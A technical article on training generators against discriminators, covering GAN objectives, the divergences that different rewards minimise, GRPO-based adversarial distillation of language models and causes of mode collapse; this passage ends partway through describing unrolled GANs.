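# Training a generator against a discriminator to match the high-probability outputs of a target distribution

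## Generators, discriminators and high-probability regions

Adversarial training teaches one machine-learning model to imitate a source of examples with the help of a second model. The first model, the generator, produces outputs such as pictures or text. The second, the discriminator, learns to tell genuine examples from generated ones, and its score serves as the generator's training signal. Together the two models form a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) and tested it on small images of digits, faces and everyday objects. Later work applied the method to language, where it faces difficulties that don't arise with images.

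The genuine examples are samples from a target distribution, p, which gives every possible output x a probability p(x). Nobody can write down p for photographs, but anyone can collect samples. The same problem arises with commercial language models. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using its answers, without access to its probabilities. In both cases, the task is to train a generator, with its own distribution q, so that its samples resemble those of p.

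Maximum likelihood, the most common kind of training, needs only samples from the target distribution. It raises the probability q(x) that the generator gives to each sample, so q(x) must be computable. For a language model it is, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive words. However, maximum likelihood does not evaluate the generator's own outputs. That would require the target probability p(x) of those outputs, which is unavailable, but a discriminator can provide a learned substitute.

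### The two-player game

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Their generator is a neural network G that turns a vector of random noise, z, into an output G(z). Their discriminator is a network D that takes an output x and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x came from the target. The two networks play a minimax game over a single quantity V:

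min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E_{x∼p}[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average over samples. The first term is highest when the discriminator D scores genuine examples near 1, and the second is highest when D scores generated ones near 0. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it. Since G appears only in the second term, it can lower V only by producing outputs that D scores as genuine.

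One round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of noise vectors and turn them into generated outputs. Draw a batch of the same size from the target examples.
2. Score both batches with D, and move D's weights a small step in the direction that raises V.
3. Draw fresh noise, generate a new batch and score it with D. Move G's weights a small step in the direction that lowers log(1 − D(G(z))).

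The published algorithm allows several discriminator steps for each generator step, but the experiments used one, which requires the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion in every round would take too much computation and would make it overfit a finite set of examples. The paper also makes a practical change to step 3. Early in training, the outputs are so poor that D classifies them as fake with near certainty. log(1 − D) is then almost flat, so the generator receives very little gradient. Maximising log D(G(z)) gives a much stronger gradient then, but it also changes which measure of mismatch the generator reduces.

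In this scheme, the generator receives no target examples directly and learns about p only through D, so training cannot correct a difference between p and q that D fails to detect.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game's optimum is q = p, where the discriminator can do no better than output ½ for every input. Their proof that training reaches this optimum assumes models of unlimited capacity, a discriminator that reaches its best response before each generator update, and updates made directly to the distribution q. Real training instead adjusts the weights of finite networks. Goodfellow acknowledged in his later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that there was then no theoretical argument for or against convergence in that setting, and reported that in practice the two networks often undo each other's progress.

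### Modes, coverage and three divergences

A mode is a region of outputs that has much higher probability than its surroundings. In a collection of handwritten digits, the images of each numeral form a mode, since an image halfway between a 3 and a 7 is rare. Coverage is how much of the target's variety the generator can produce. Mode collapse is a severe loss of coverage, in which the generator produces only a few of the target's modes. The review *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) illustrates it with a generator that was trained on all ten digits but ended up producing only sixes.

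According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, such complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse is common. A generator may repeat the same colours and textures, or produce different views of the same dog. Someone inspecting the results by eye can miss this, because each picture can look excellent on its own. Detecting the lost variety requires comparing many samples with the target.

To say how far q is from p, one needs a divergence, a number that is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Two of the three that matter here are versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the order of its arguments. Forward KL averages over the target's outputs:

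KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

Forward KL heavily penalises a generator for missing target outputs. If the target produces x reasonably often and q(x) is close to zero, the logarithm becomes very large and is weighted by p(x). Outputs that only the generator produces have p(x) = 0, so they add nothing to the sum themselves. They increase the divergence only indirectly, by using up probability that q could have placed on real target outputs.

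Maximising likelihood is equivalent to minimising forward KL divergence. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) splits the divergence between the training examples and the model into two parts. One depends only on the examples, and the other is minus the average log-probability that the model gives them. Training can change only the second part, so minimising the divergence means maximising that average.

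Reverse KL swaps the roles and averages over the generator's outputs:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

The penalty is now large when the generator produces something the target rarely gives, because p(x) is in the denominator. An output that the generator never produces has weight q(x) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019), a survey, points out that the two kinds of error receive completely different penalties. The formula also requires p(x) at the generator's own samples, so target samples alone are not enough to compute it.

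The third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each distribution with their even mixture m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p‖q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats p and q symmetrically and never exceeds log 2. Its logarithms contain the ratios p(x)/m(x) and q(x)/m(x), where m(x) is the average of p(x) and q(x). Neither ratio can exceed 2, because m(x) is at least half of p(x) and half of q(x). A target output to which the generator assigns zero probability therefore adds only ½ p(x) log 2 to the sum, whereas it would make forward KL infinite. In the original minimax game, the generator reduces this divergence when the discriminator is optimal.

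All three reach zero only at q = p, so a generator that could match the target perfectly would have the same best solution under each. The choice matters when the generator cannot match the target. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* gives the standard example, in which the target is a mixture of two separate bell curves and the generator can produce only one. Minimising forward KL spreads the single curve across both peaks, which puts much of its probability in the empty valley between them. This is called mode-covering behaviour. Minimising reverse KL fits the curve to one peak and ignores the other, which is called mode-seeking behaviour. The curve can settle on either peak, since each is a local minimum.

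Reverse KL gives up a mode in that picture because one bell curve cannot fit two peaks. The same tutorial notes that, in general, reverse KL favours as many of the target's modes as the generator can represent, and that GANs often end up with fewer. A collapsed generator therefore does not prove that its loss function was mode-seeking.

### Two meanings of "high-probability region"

"High-probability outputs" can mean the individual outputs with the greatest probability, or the set of outputs that together hold most of the probability. For long outputs, these can be entirely different.

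If a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, because changing any head to a tail makes a sequence nine times less probable. Yet all heads has probability 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. A typical result has about 90 heads and 10 tails, give or take three. Any particular sequence with exactly ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely than all heads, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they account for roughly 13% of all results.

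MacKay (2003) prints fifteen random draws from this distribution in *The Source Coding Theorem*, a chapter of his textbook on information theory. Each draw contains between 7 and 16 occurrences of the rarer symbol and is far less probable than the sequence with none.

Information theorists call the outputs that a distribution does produce its typical set. A distribution's entropy is the average of −log p(x) over its own samples. A sequence is typical if its −log p(x) per symbol is close to the entropy per symbol. For the 100 flips, the entropy is 46.9 bits. A sequence with ten tails also has a −log p(x) of 46.9 bits, while all heads has 15.2, far outside the set. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) gives the formal result that, for long enough sequences, the typical set holds nearly all the probability, however narrow the margin allowed around the entropy. The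 paper applies the idea to text.

Language behaves much like the coin. When a language model writes by sampling each word from its own probabilities, the texts come overwhelmingly from the typical set, as *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) explains. Always choosing the most likely next word instead tends to produce flat text that falls into repetitive loops. Aboulalaâ attributes this to maximally predictable text carrying almost no information. The two meanings differ less when one answer has most of the probability, as with a question about the capital of France.

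Imitating a distribution therefore means producing its typical outputs. In the coin problem, a generator that always produced all heads would be producing the most probable sequence, but it would imitate the target very poorly. A discriminator could immediately distinguish it from the target, which hardly ever produces that sequence.

"Mode" has the same ambiguity. Statisticians often use the word for the single most probable outcome, and in that sense the coin's mode is all heads. In work on mode collapse, it means a region of outcomes. Suppose the target first picks at random between the coin above and another that lands heads only 10% of the time, and then flips the chosen coin 100 times. Its samples fall into two modes, one with about 90 heads and one with about 10. A mode-seeking generator might produce only sequences from the first. It would miss half the target's variety, but each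 sequence would still be an ordinary sample of the target. That loss may not matter to someone who wants one good answer per question, but it will matter to someone who wants the full range of answers.

### Why text needs a different update

Step 3 of the game relies on the discriminator's score to guide the generator through its output, which works for images. A slight change in the generator's weights slightly changes the pixels, which slightly changes the score. The chain rule then gives a gradient from the score, through every pixel, back to the weights.

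A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. At each position it computes a probability for every token and then draws one at random. A slight change in the weights shifts those probabilities smoothly, but the token drawn either stays the same or changes to a different one, so no gradient can pass from the discriminator's score through the sampled text to the weights. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* listed this as an open limitation of GANs and suggested replacing the draw with a smooth approximation, generating continuous values that a later step decodes into words, or using REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning.

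REINFORCE is the simplest policy gradient method. Such methods treat the discriminator's score as a reward, r(y), for a finished text y, and they never need to know how the score would change if the text were slightly different. They rest on an identity in which ∇ is the gradient with respect to the generator's weights:

∇ E_{y∼q}[r(y)] = E_{y∼q}[r(y) ∇ log q(y)]

The equation follows from ∇q(y) = q(y) ∇ log q(y), with the reward function held fixed during the update. The right-hand side can be estimated by sampling texts from the generator, scoring them with the discriminator, and computing how the generator's weights affect the log-probability of each text. The update then raises the probability of high-scoring texts relative to low-scoring ones. It misses any kind of text that the generator never samples, because the discriminator never scores it.

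The usual choice for large language models is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. As *HDPO* (2026) describes it, the generator writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm converts each reward r_i into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ:

A_i = (r_i − μ)/σ

If four answers score 3, 3, 1 and 1, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the first two get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training makes the first two more probable and the last two less probable. Adding ten points to every score would leave the advantages unchanged, which helps when the scores come from a discriminator whose average score drifts as it learns. GRPO also clips the update, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value when the model wrote the answers. In the adversarial version for text,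 *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds a KL penalty that keeps the generator near a frozen reference model.

Policy gradients are now used for images as well as text. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes Adv-GRPO, an image-generation method that uses a discriminator's score directly as the reward in GRPO, even though with images the gradient could pass from the discriminator to the generator.

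Reinforcement learning gives a text generator a much coarser signal than an image generator can get from a discriminator, which can show how each pixel should change. Under GRPO, a whole answer receives one number, and every token in it gets the same advantage, as *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) explains. If a single clumsy sentence reveals that a long answer was generated, the update makes the good sentences less likely too, and only comparisons across many samples can identify which words lowered the score.

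## What the discriminator's score rewards

An optimal discriminator scores each output by the ratio of its probability under the target p to its probability under the generator q. It gives high scores to outputs that the generator produces too rarely, which need not be the outputs that the target produces most often. The training loss turns this ratio into a signal for the generator, and each common loss reduces a different divergence between p and q.

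### From a classifier to a density ratio

For discrete outputs, the objective V of the two-player game is a sum with one term for each output x:

p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))

A discriminator with unlimited capacity can choose D(x) separately for every x, so it can maximise each term on its own. The derivative with respect to D(x) is p(x)/D(x) − q(x)/(1 − D(x)). Setting it to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

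D\*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is the answer a statistician would give. If half of the examples come from each source, then p/(p + q) is the fraction of the copies of x that came from the target. Dividing D\* by 1 − D\* cancels the shared denominator, so

log [D\*(x) / (1 − D\*(x))] = log [p(x)/q(x)]

The left-hand side is called the logit, the raw number that a typical classifier network computes before squashing it into the range from 0 to 1. A well-trained classifier therefore estimates the log density ratio after learning only from samples and labels, without anyone computing p.

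Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The target gives them with probabilities p = (0.60, 0.02, 0.38), so A and C are its two modes and B is rare. A narrow generator almost always gives A, with q = (0.96, 0.02, 0.02). The optimal discriminator scores the three answers 0.38, 0.50 and 0.95, and their logits are −0.47, 0 and 2.94. A, the target's most probable answer, has the lowest score because the generator overproduces it. B scores 0.50 because the generator gives it as rarely as the target does. C has the highest score because the target gives it 19 times as often as the generator does.

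Discriminators for language models often use the Bradley–Terry loss instead, which trains a scorer to rate one item of a pair above the other. Here each pair is a target answer y and a generated answer y′ to the same prompt, and the loss is log(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))), where r is the score. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* proves that the best possible score is again the log density ratio, up to a constant.

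The argument looks at one pair of answers, a and b, at a time. The target supplied a and the generator supplied b with probability p(a)q(b), and it happened the other way round with probability p(b)q(a). The loss on these pairs is smallest when the difference in scores equals the logarithm of the odds:

r(a) − r(b) = log [p(a)q(b) / (p(b)q(a))] = log [p(a)/q(a)] − log [p(b)/q(b)]

One assignment of scores satisfies this condition for all pairs: r(y) = log [p(y)/q(y)] + c. The proof assumes a finite set of answers, positive probabilities and a scorer that can represent any function. The constant c can differ between prompts because the loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so scores on different prompts cannot be compared. GRPO doesn't need to compare them because it subtracts the average score of each prompt's group, which cancels c.

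### The divergence behind each reward

Suppose the discriminator is optimal for the current generator and stays fixed while the generator takes one small step. If the generator receives a reward r(x) for each output, the gradient of its average reward is Σ r(x) ∇q(x). The gradient of any divergence F between the two distributions has the same form, Σ [∂F/∂q(x)] ∇q(x). A step that raises the average reward is therefore a step downhill on F whenever

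r(x) = −∂F/∂q(x)

Adding a constant to the reward r does not change the generator's expected gradient, because the probabilities q(x) always sum to one. One can find which divergence a reward corresponds to by differentiating candidate divergences with respect to q(x) until a derivative matches the reward.

Using the discriminator's logit as the reward trains the generator to minimize reverse KL, Σ q log(q/p). The derivative of reverse KL with respect to q is log(q/p) + 1. Reversing the sign and dropping the constant leaves log(p/q), which the logit estimates. The same holds for a Bradley–Terry score.

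In the original minimax game, the generator minimizes log(1 − D), so its reward is −log(1 − D). The derivative of twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence with respect to q is log[2q/(p + q)], which equals log(1 − D\*) plus log 2. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, so with an optimal discriminator the original loss gives the generator the same gradient as twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

**The non-saturating loss.** This is the practical replacement that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended, with log D as the reward. Since D\* = (p/q)(1 − D\*), it splits into two parts:

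log D\* = log(p/q) + log(1 − D\*)

The first part is the reward for reverse KL. The second is the original reward with its sign reversed, so training on it ascends the gradient of twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that training on both parts together descends the gradient of KL(q‖p) − 2JS. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) showed that this expression equals 2 KL(m‖p), where m is the even mixture (p + q)/2, and called it the softened reverse KL. It is a proper divergence, never negative and zero only at q = p, so the minus sign is not a flaw, although Arjovsky and Bottou worried about it because it seems to push the two distributions apart.

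Some recent work on language models uses the discriminator's probability D as the reward. This corresponds to minimizing KL(p‖m) = Σ p log[2p/(p + q)], whose derivative with respect to q is −p/(p + q), or −D\*. This divergence is the term in the Jensen–Shannon divergence that averages over the target's outputs.

Forward KL has the derivative −p/q, so its reward is the ratio p/q, or D/(1 − D). Berger and Sebag (2018) showed in *New Losses for Generative Adversarial Learning* that a discriminator can therefore also serve a mode-covering objective, but they considered this loss hardly suited to gradient training. Without a logarithm, the reward has an enormous range. In practice, D was close to zero early in training, so the gradients vanished and the generator stopped improving.

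Shannon and colleagues tested the theory on a problem small enough to plot. The target was an even mixture of two bell curves, one narrow and one wide, and the generator was a single bell curve with an adjustable mean and width. They trained it for 4,000 updates with each of several rewards, including the original, non-saturating and logit rewards. Every run ended close to the minimum of the divergence that corresponds to its reward in the theory, and using the exact optimal discriminator gave the same result as using a learned one.

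### Value and gradient can disagree

These derivations hold D fixed, although D\* depends on q, so it changes whenever the generator does. This makes no difference for the original loss, because D\* maximises V, and near a maximum a small change in D leaves V unchanged to first order. The argument does not apply when the generator's reward is not the quantity that the discriminator maximises.

Under an optimal discriminator, the ratio reward's average over the generator's outputs is Σ q · (p/q), which is 1 for every generator that can produce all the target's outputs. The average reward therefore stays at 1 even while each update lowers forward KL, so it can't be used to track progress.

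A similar gap affects a result about the reward D. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train language models with a reward that multiplies a correctness check by the discriminator's probability. Leaving the correctness check aside, they substitute D\* into the average reward and obtain

Σ q D\* = Σ pq/(p + q) = ½ − ¼ Σ (p − q)²/(p + q)

The last sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, and they conclude that using D as the reward corresponds to minimising it. The formula correctly gives the value of the reward at the optimal discriminator, but the generator's update treats D as fixed, so it follows a different gradient. The derivative of pq/(p + q) with respect to q is p²/(p + q)², which is D\* squared, so the generator would need D² as its reward to descend the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. With D as the reward, it descends KL(p‖m) instead.

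Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, cite the Vincze–Le Cam result as theoretical motivation for using D as their only reward. The correction applies to their method too, but it doesn't affect the practical reasons for using D. Damani and colleagues wanted a reward that is never negative, so that becoming correct more often can't lower the objective, and bounded, to limit the noise in policy-gradient estimates. Of the four rewards they compare, only D has both properties. Bou and colleagues say they chose D empirically, for stability.

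For two of the other candidate rewards, the value and the gradient correspond to the same divergence. The logit gives reverse KL in both cases, and the square root of p/q gives the squared Hellinger distance, apart from a factor of two. The two differ for the reward −log(1 − D). Damani and colleagues label it one-sided Jensen–Shannon after its value, but its gradient with D fixed follows the full Jensen–Shannon divergence.

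Berger and Sebag raise a more practical doubt about all such derivations. The true gradient of the Jensen–Shannon divergence contains an average over target samples. Training with a fixed discriminator replaces that average with one over generated samples, weighted by p/q. The two averages are equal when computed exactly. With a small batch from a generator that rarely overlaps the target, the estimate has very high variance, because most of the weight belongs to outputs that the batch doesn't contain.

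### Letting the designer choose

All the divergences above belong to one family. An f-divergence takes a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it over the generator's outputs:

D_f(p, q) = Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x))

Choosing f(u) = u log u gives forward KL, and f(u) = −log u gives reverse KL. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) built a training method on this in *f-GAN*. The designer picks f, and the discriminator T then maximises

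E_{x∼p}[T(x)] − E_{x∼q}[f\*(T(x))]

where f\*(t) is the largest value of ut − f(u) over all u. For any T this expression is at most D_f, and it reaches D_f when T(x) = f′(p(x)/q(x)). So the discriminator estimates the chosen divergence from below and the generator reduces the estimate. At the optimum the generator's reward is u f′(u) − f(u), with u = p/q. This reproduces the ratio for forward KL and the logit for reverse KL.

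Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of bell curves. The exact best fit under forward KL had a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 1.83. The best fit under reverse KL was narrower, with a mean of 1.58 and a standard deviation of 1.63, and the Jensen–Shannon fit fell between the two. Adversarial training came within 0.03 of each of these means. Each generator scored best on the divergence it was trained on. For example, forward KL was 0.28 for the generator trained on it and 0.35 for the one trained on reverse KL.

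The paper also recommends a non-saturating version of every f-GAN loss. This version replaces f with another function, whose second derivative is f″(u)/u. Applied to forward KL, the change produces reverse KL, so a designer who chose forward KL for its coverage would get the opposite preference. The paper justifies the change on the grounds that it preserves the stationary point, but Shannon and colleagues found that argument to be wrong for a generator that can't match the target.

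Every optimal f-GAN discriminator is a function of p/q, so a simpler way to choose among these objectives is to use the same ordinary classifier for any of them. Shannon and colleagues train the discriminator with the usual loss, then use its logit to compute the reward that the generator's divergence requires.

*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) describes another way to adjust the objective, by changing the proportion of target and generated examples in the discriminator's training data. With a share π of target examples, the original loss follows a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence. After rescaling, this divergence tends to forward KL as π approaches 0 and to reverse KL as π approaches 1.

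### Two imperfect generators compared

Comparing two bad generators shows how much the choice matters. The narrow generator from before, with q = (0.96, 0.02, 0.02), nearly always gives A. A spread generator gives each answer a third of the time, so it covers both of the target's modes but gives B far too often. The target is still (0.60, 0.02, 0.38). The table lists each generator's divergence from the target, using natural logarithms, with the lower value in bold.

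| Generator's reward | Divergence it follows | Narrow | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| D/(1 − D) | Forward KL | 0.837 | **0.346** |
| −log(1 − D), original | Jensen–Shannon | 0.120 | **0.104** |
| Logit, or Bradley–Terry score | Reverse KL | **0.392** | 0.698 |
| log D, non-saturating | KL(q‖p) − 2JS | **0.153** | 0.490 |
| D | KL(p‖m) | **0.086** | 0.131 |

The narrow generator scores better than the spread one under only one of the three standard divergences, reverse KL. Forward KL penalises it heavily because it almost never produces C, which alone adds 0.38 × log 19, or 1.12. The largest penalty under reverse KL is 0.94, for the spread generator's many B answers. Jensen–Shannon limits both kinds of penalty and gives the two generators nearly equal scores.

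The narrow generator also scores better in the last two rows. This is expected for the non-saturating loss, which is related to reverse KL. It is less obvious for the reward D, because KL(p‖m) averages over the target's outputs, as forward KL does. But m limits the penalty for a missing output, as it does in the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Vincze–Le Cam divergence ranks the generators the other way, at 0.407 for the narrow one and 0.357 for the spread one, so confusing the reward's value with its gradient would lead to the wrong prediction here.

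Shannon and colleagues describe such preferences in general terms with two tail weights, L and R. L measures how severely a divergence penalizes outputs that the generator greatly overproduces, and R does the same for outputs that it greatly underproduces. They are defined so that, with u = p/q, f″(u) behaves like u^(−L) as u approaches zero and like u^(R−3) as u grows without limit. Forward KL has weights (L, R) = (1, 2), reverse KL has (2, 1), and Jensen–Shannon has (1, 1). The non-saturating loss has (2, 0), so it penalizes missing outputs even less than reverse KL does. For the reward D, f″(u) is 1/(u(1 + u)²), which gives weights (1, 0). It therefore penalizes overproduction as Jensen–Shannon does but penalizes large omissions less.

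In the table, Jensen–Shannon narrowly agrees with forward KL, but one example with three answers can't show how a divergence behaves in general. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* illustrates a case where a generator that can't match the target behaves, under Jensen–Shannon, more as it would under reverse KL than forward KL.

### When a preference for modes appears

All five divergences in the table are smallest when q = p, so a preference for modes appears only when the generator cannot match the target.

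The reason is that all five rewards increase with p/q, so each is highest for C when the generator is narrow. Suppose the generator has a separate adjustable parameter for each answer, equal to the logarithm of that answer's unnormalised probability. The average push on C's parameter is then q(C) times the amount by which C's reward exceeds the average reward. If the rewards are made comparable by scaling them so that the five divergences agree for small mismatches, the push on C is 0.360 for forward KL, 0.098 for Jensen–Shannon, 0.067 for reverse KL, 0.044 for D and 0.035 for the non-saturating loss. All five would raise C's probability, but forward KL pushes about ten times as hard as the non-saturating loss, so the choice of reward affects how quickly an unrestricted generator recovers a neglected mode.

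The original and non-saturating losses have different fixed points when the generator is restricted. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the two losses have the same fixed point. Shannon and colleagues point out that this is true when q is unrestricted, but that every divergence then has the same fixed point.

For the most extreme restriction, the result can be calculated exactly. Suppose the target is a mixture of separate components with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and the generator can produce only one of them. If it reproduces component j perfectly, its reverse KL from the whole target is −log w_j, so the best choice is the component with the greatest weight. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use this calculation in *CoDMD*, a paper on fast video generation, to explain why generators that work in only a few steps lose variety. If the generator's copy of the component is imperfect, the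 cost becomes

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_j) − log w_j

where p_j is the distribution within component j. Reverse KL thus trades the quality of the fit against the weight of the mode. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the heavier mode has an advantage of log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the generator can fit the lighter mode better by more than that, the lighter mode wins. So even in the textbook case, reverse KL leads to the most probable region only if the generator can imitate that region about as well as the others.

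A real network lies somewhere between these extremes, and we can't tell where from the loss alone. Shannon and colleagues studied StyleGAN, a face generator trained with a variant of the non-saturating loss, by plotting its discriminator's scores for real and generated pictures. The discriminator could usually distinguish the two, but no group of real pictures had the extreme scores one would expect if the generator had lost whole modes. This evidence is indirect, because it depends on the discriminator detecting what is missing. Still, it suggests that a loss with a mode-seeking divergence need not produce substantial mode-seeking in a capable generator.

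### What GRPO, a KL penalty and an imperfect discriminator change

In language model training, GRPO's normalisation of the scores is one of several steps between the ideal reward and the actual update. Subtracting the group's mean leaves the divergence unchanged. For a very large group, dividing by the standard deviation changes only the length of the step on that prompt. This gives more weight to prompts whose scores vary little, so training no longer follows the unweighted average of the divergence over all prompts.

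In small groups, normalisation can make different rewards produce the same advantages. If the narrow generator writes seven A answers and one C, every reward in the table gives C an advantage of 2.65 and each A an advantage of −0.38. When a group contains only two distinct scores, the advantages depend on how many answers have each score and not on how far apart the scores are. The choice of reward matters when a third score appears. With six A answers, one B and one C, the advantage of B is −0.01 under the logit and +0.16 under D.

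As q approaches p, the true scores become nearly equal, so the remaining differences are mostly the discriminator's errors. The standard deviation of the scores also shrinks, and normalisation divides by it, which enlarges these errors to the size of a normal signal. Damani and colleagues leave out the division, while Bou and colleagues keep it.

A KL penalty moves the optimum itself. If the generator follows reverse KL and also pays β KL(q‖q₀) for departing from a reference model q₀, then even an unrestricted generator no longer ends at p. It ends at

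q(x) ∝ p(x)^(1/(1+β)) · q₀(x)^(β/(1+β))

which is a compromise between the target and the reference. *Persistent Negatives* uses a coefficient of 0.001. At that strength, if the reference gives an answer a million times less often than the target does, the answer's weight falls by only about 1.4% before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. With GRPO, the division by the standard deviation σ turns the effective coefficient into βσ, so the balance also varies between prompts. And the penalty is itself a reverse KL: it discourages answers that are rare under the reference much more than it protects the variety that the reference has.

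The remaining assumption is that the discriminator is optimal, which no real discriminator is. A discriminator can fall short of the ideal because its input is limited. Damani and colleagues give their discriminator only selected features of an answer, such as short descriptions of plot, style and tone for stories, or the final program without the reasoning that led to it for repaired computer code. The ratio then compares the distributions of those features, and the generator receives no signal about anything the features omit.

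D\* is correct only for the generator that produced the discriminator's examples, so the ratio is slightly out of date after each generator update. A generator trained for long against a frozen discriminator would concentrate its probability on the highest-scoring outputs instead of approaching p.

A discriminator that is too good also makes the generator harder to train. Arjovsky and Bottou consider targets and generators whose outputs lie on thin surfaces within the space of all possible images. Unless those surfaces line up exactly, a perfect discriminator exists, and its slope is zero almost everywhere on them. The gradient of the original loss therefore vanishes as the discriminator improves. They confirmed this by freezing an image generator and training a new discriminator against it. After 4,000 discriminator steps, the gradient had shrunk by as much as five orders of magnitude. With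 the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew and became very noisy, and updates along it made the pictures visibly worse.

Policy gradients need differences between the scores of sampled answers, though they don't use the discriminator's slope. If a confident discriminator gives two answers probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001, their rewards differ by 0.0009 when the reward is the probability D, and by 2.3 when it is the logit. GRPO's normalisation would enlarge the 0.0009 difference, along with any noise in it.

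To avoid this situation, both recent language-model papers pause the discriminator when it becomes too accurate. Damani and colleagues set the threshold at 80%. On an even mix of target and generated answers, the highest accuracy a discriminator can reach is ½ + ¼ Σ|p(x) − q(x)|. For the narrow generator in the example, this maximum is 68%, so the pause would never take effect. The pause holds the discriminator back from its optimum only when the generator is still far from the target, which is when the derived divergences describe training least reliably.

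*Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) disputes that GAN training has to reduce a divergence at every step. Its main example is a non-saturating GAN that succeeds on a task where the Jensen–Shannon divergence provides no useful gradient. Shannon and colleagues reply that the non-saturating loss follows the softened reverse KL, which has a strong gradient on that task. The example therefore refutes the Jensen–Shannon account of this loss, but not the idea that the loss reduces a divergence. Even so, they describe GAN training only as approximate divergence minimisation, because a discriminator with limited capacity and limited training never supplies the exact gradient.

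## Why modes go missing, and tests where every mode is known

Generators often lose modes that their networks could represent. A divergence can explain why a generator too small for its target loses a mode, but not why one with enough capacity does, because all the common losses have their best solution at q = p when the generator can represent p. The known causes lie in training: which outputs the generator samples, how the two networks react to each other, and how much a discriminator of limited size can detect.

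### Modes that the generator rarely samples

The narrow generator from earlier writes C, the target's second mode, only 2% of the time. An optimal discriminator gives C a logit of 2.94, the highest of the three answers. Policy-gradient training can use that score only when the generator writes C, and the chance that a group of eight answers contains no C is 0.98^8, or 85%.

Most of those groups have no effect, because in 72% of all groups every answer is A, so the scores are equal and the advantages are zero. Another 13% contain at least one B but no C. B's logit is higher than A's, so the update makes B more likely, even though B is rare in the target. In a group of seven A answers and one B, GRPO gives B an advantage of 2.65, the same as C would get in its place, so it initially raises B's probability almost as fast as C's. If the discriminator keeps up with the generator, this continues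 until B makes up about 3% of the answers, when its logit falls below A's.

A rarer mode is harder to recover. If the generator gives C once in 10,000 answers, only one group in 1,250 contains it, and you would need nearly 7,000 answers for an even chance of seeing it once. The average push on a mode is proportional to how often the generator produces it, so the push that could restore a mode weakens as the mode becomes rarer.

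Image generators depend less on luck because they receive the gradient of the discriminator's score as well as its value. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* compares this to a strange kind of reinforcement learning in which the learner has access to the gradient of its reward. But the gradient at a picture of a 3 shows only how the score changes for slightly different pictures, so if no sample is near the missing 7s, the generator learns nothing about them.

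### The best reply to a frozen discriminator

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that the best generator for any fixed discriminator puts all its probability on the single output that the discriminator scores highest. They therefore describe each ordinary generator update as a partial collapse towards a single point.

In the three-answer example, the generator scores highest against the first discriminator by always answering C. Retraining the discriminator on that generator would lower C's score from 0.95 to 0.28 and give A and B a score of 1, since the generator no longer produces either. The generator would then score highest by always answering A or always answering B. These score the same, even though one is the target's most common answer and the other its rarest. The generator can match the target only if the discriminator is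 updated continually, so that C's score falls while the generator is still moving towards C.

The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes the same problem in terms of the order of the two optimisations. If the generator minimises V against the discriminator's best response, the solution is the target distribution. In the reverse order, the generator minimises V against a fixed discriminator, so it maps every noise vector to the output that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Gradient steps on both networks do not clearly favour either order, and in practice they often behave like the second.

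The two networks can also keep adjusting to each other without converging. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) gives a minimal example in which one player adjusts x to reduce the product xy while the other adjusts y to increase it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, but gradient descent circles around it. If both players update at once, any finite step size makes the path spiral slowly outwards.

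Metz and colleagues showed the same behaviour in an ordinary GAN whose target was a ring of eight small bell curves in the plane. The generator put nearly all its probability on one curve, moved to another once the discriminator had learned to reject the first, and continued round the ring without ever covering all eight at once.

Their remedy, unrolling, lets the generator anticipate the discriminator's response:

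1. Copy the discriminator and simulate k of its training steps against the current generator.
2. Compute the generator's loss with the updated copy, and differentiate through the k simulated steps as well as through the score.
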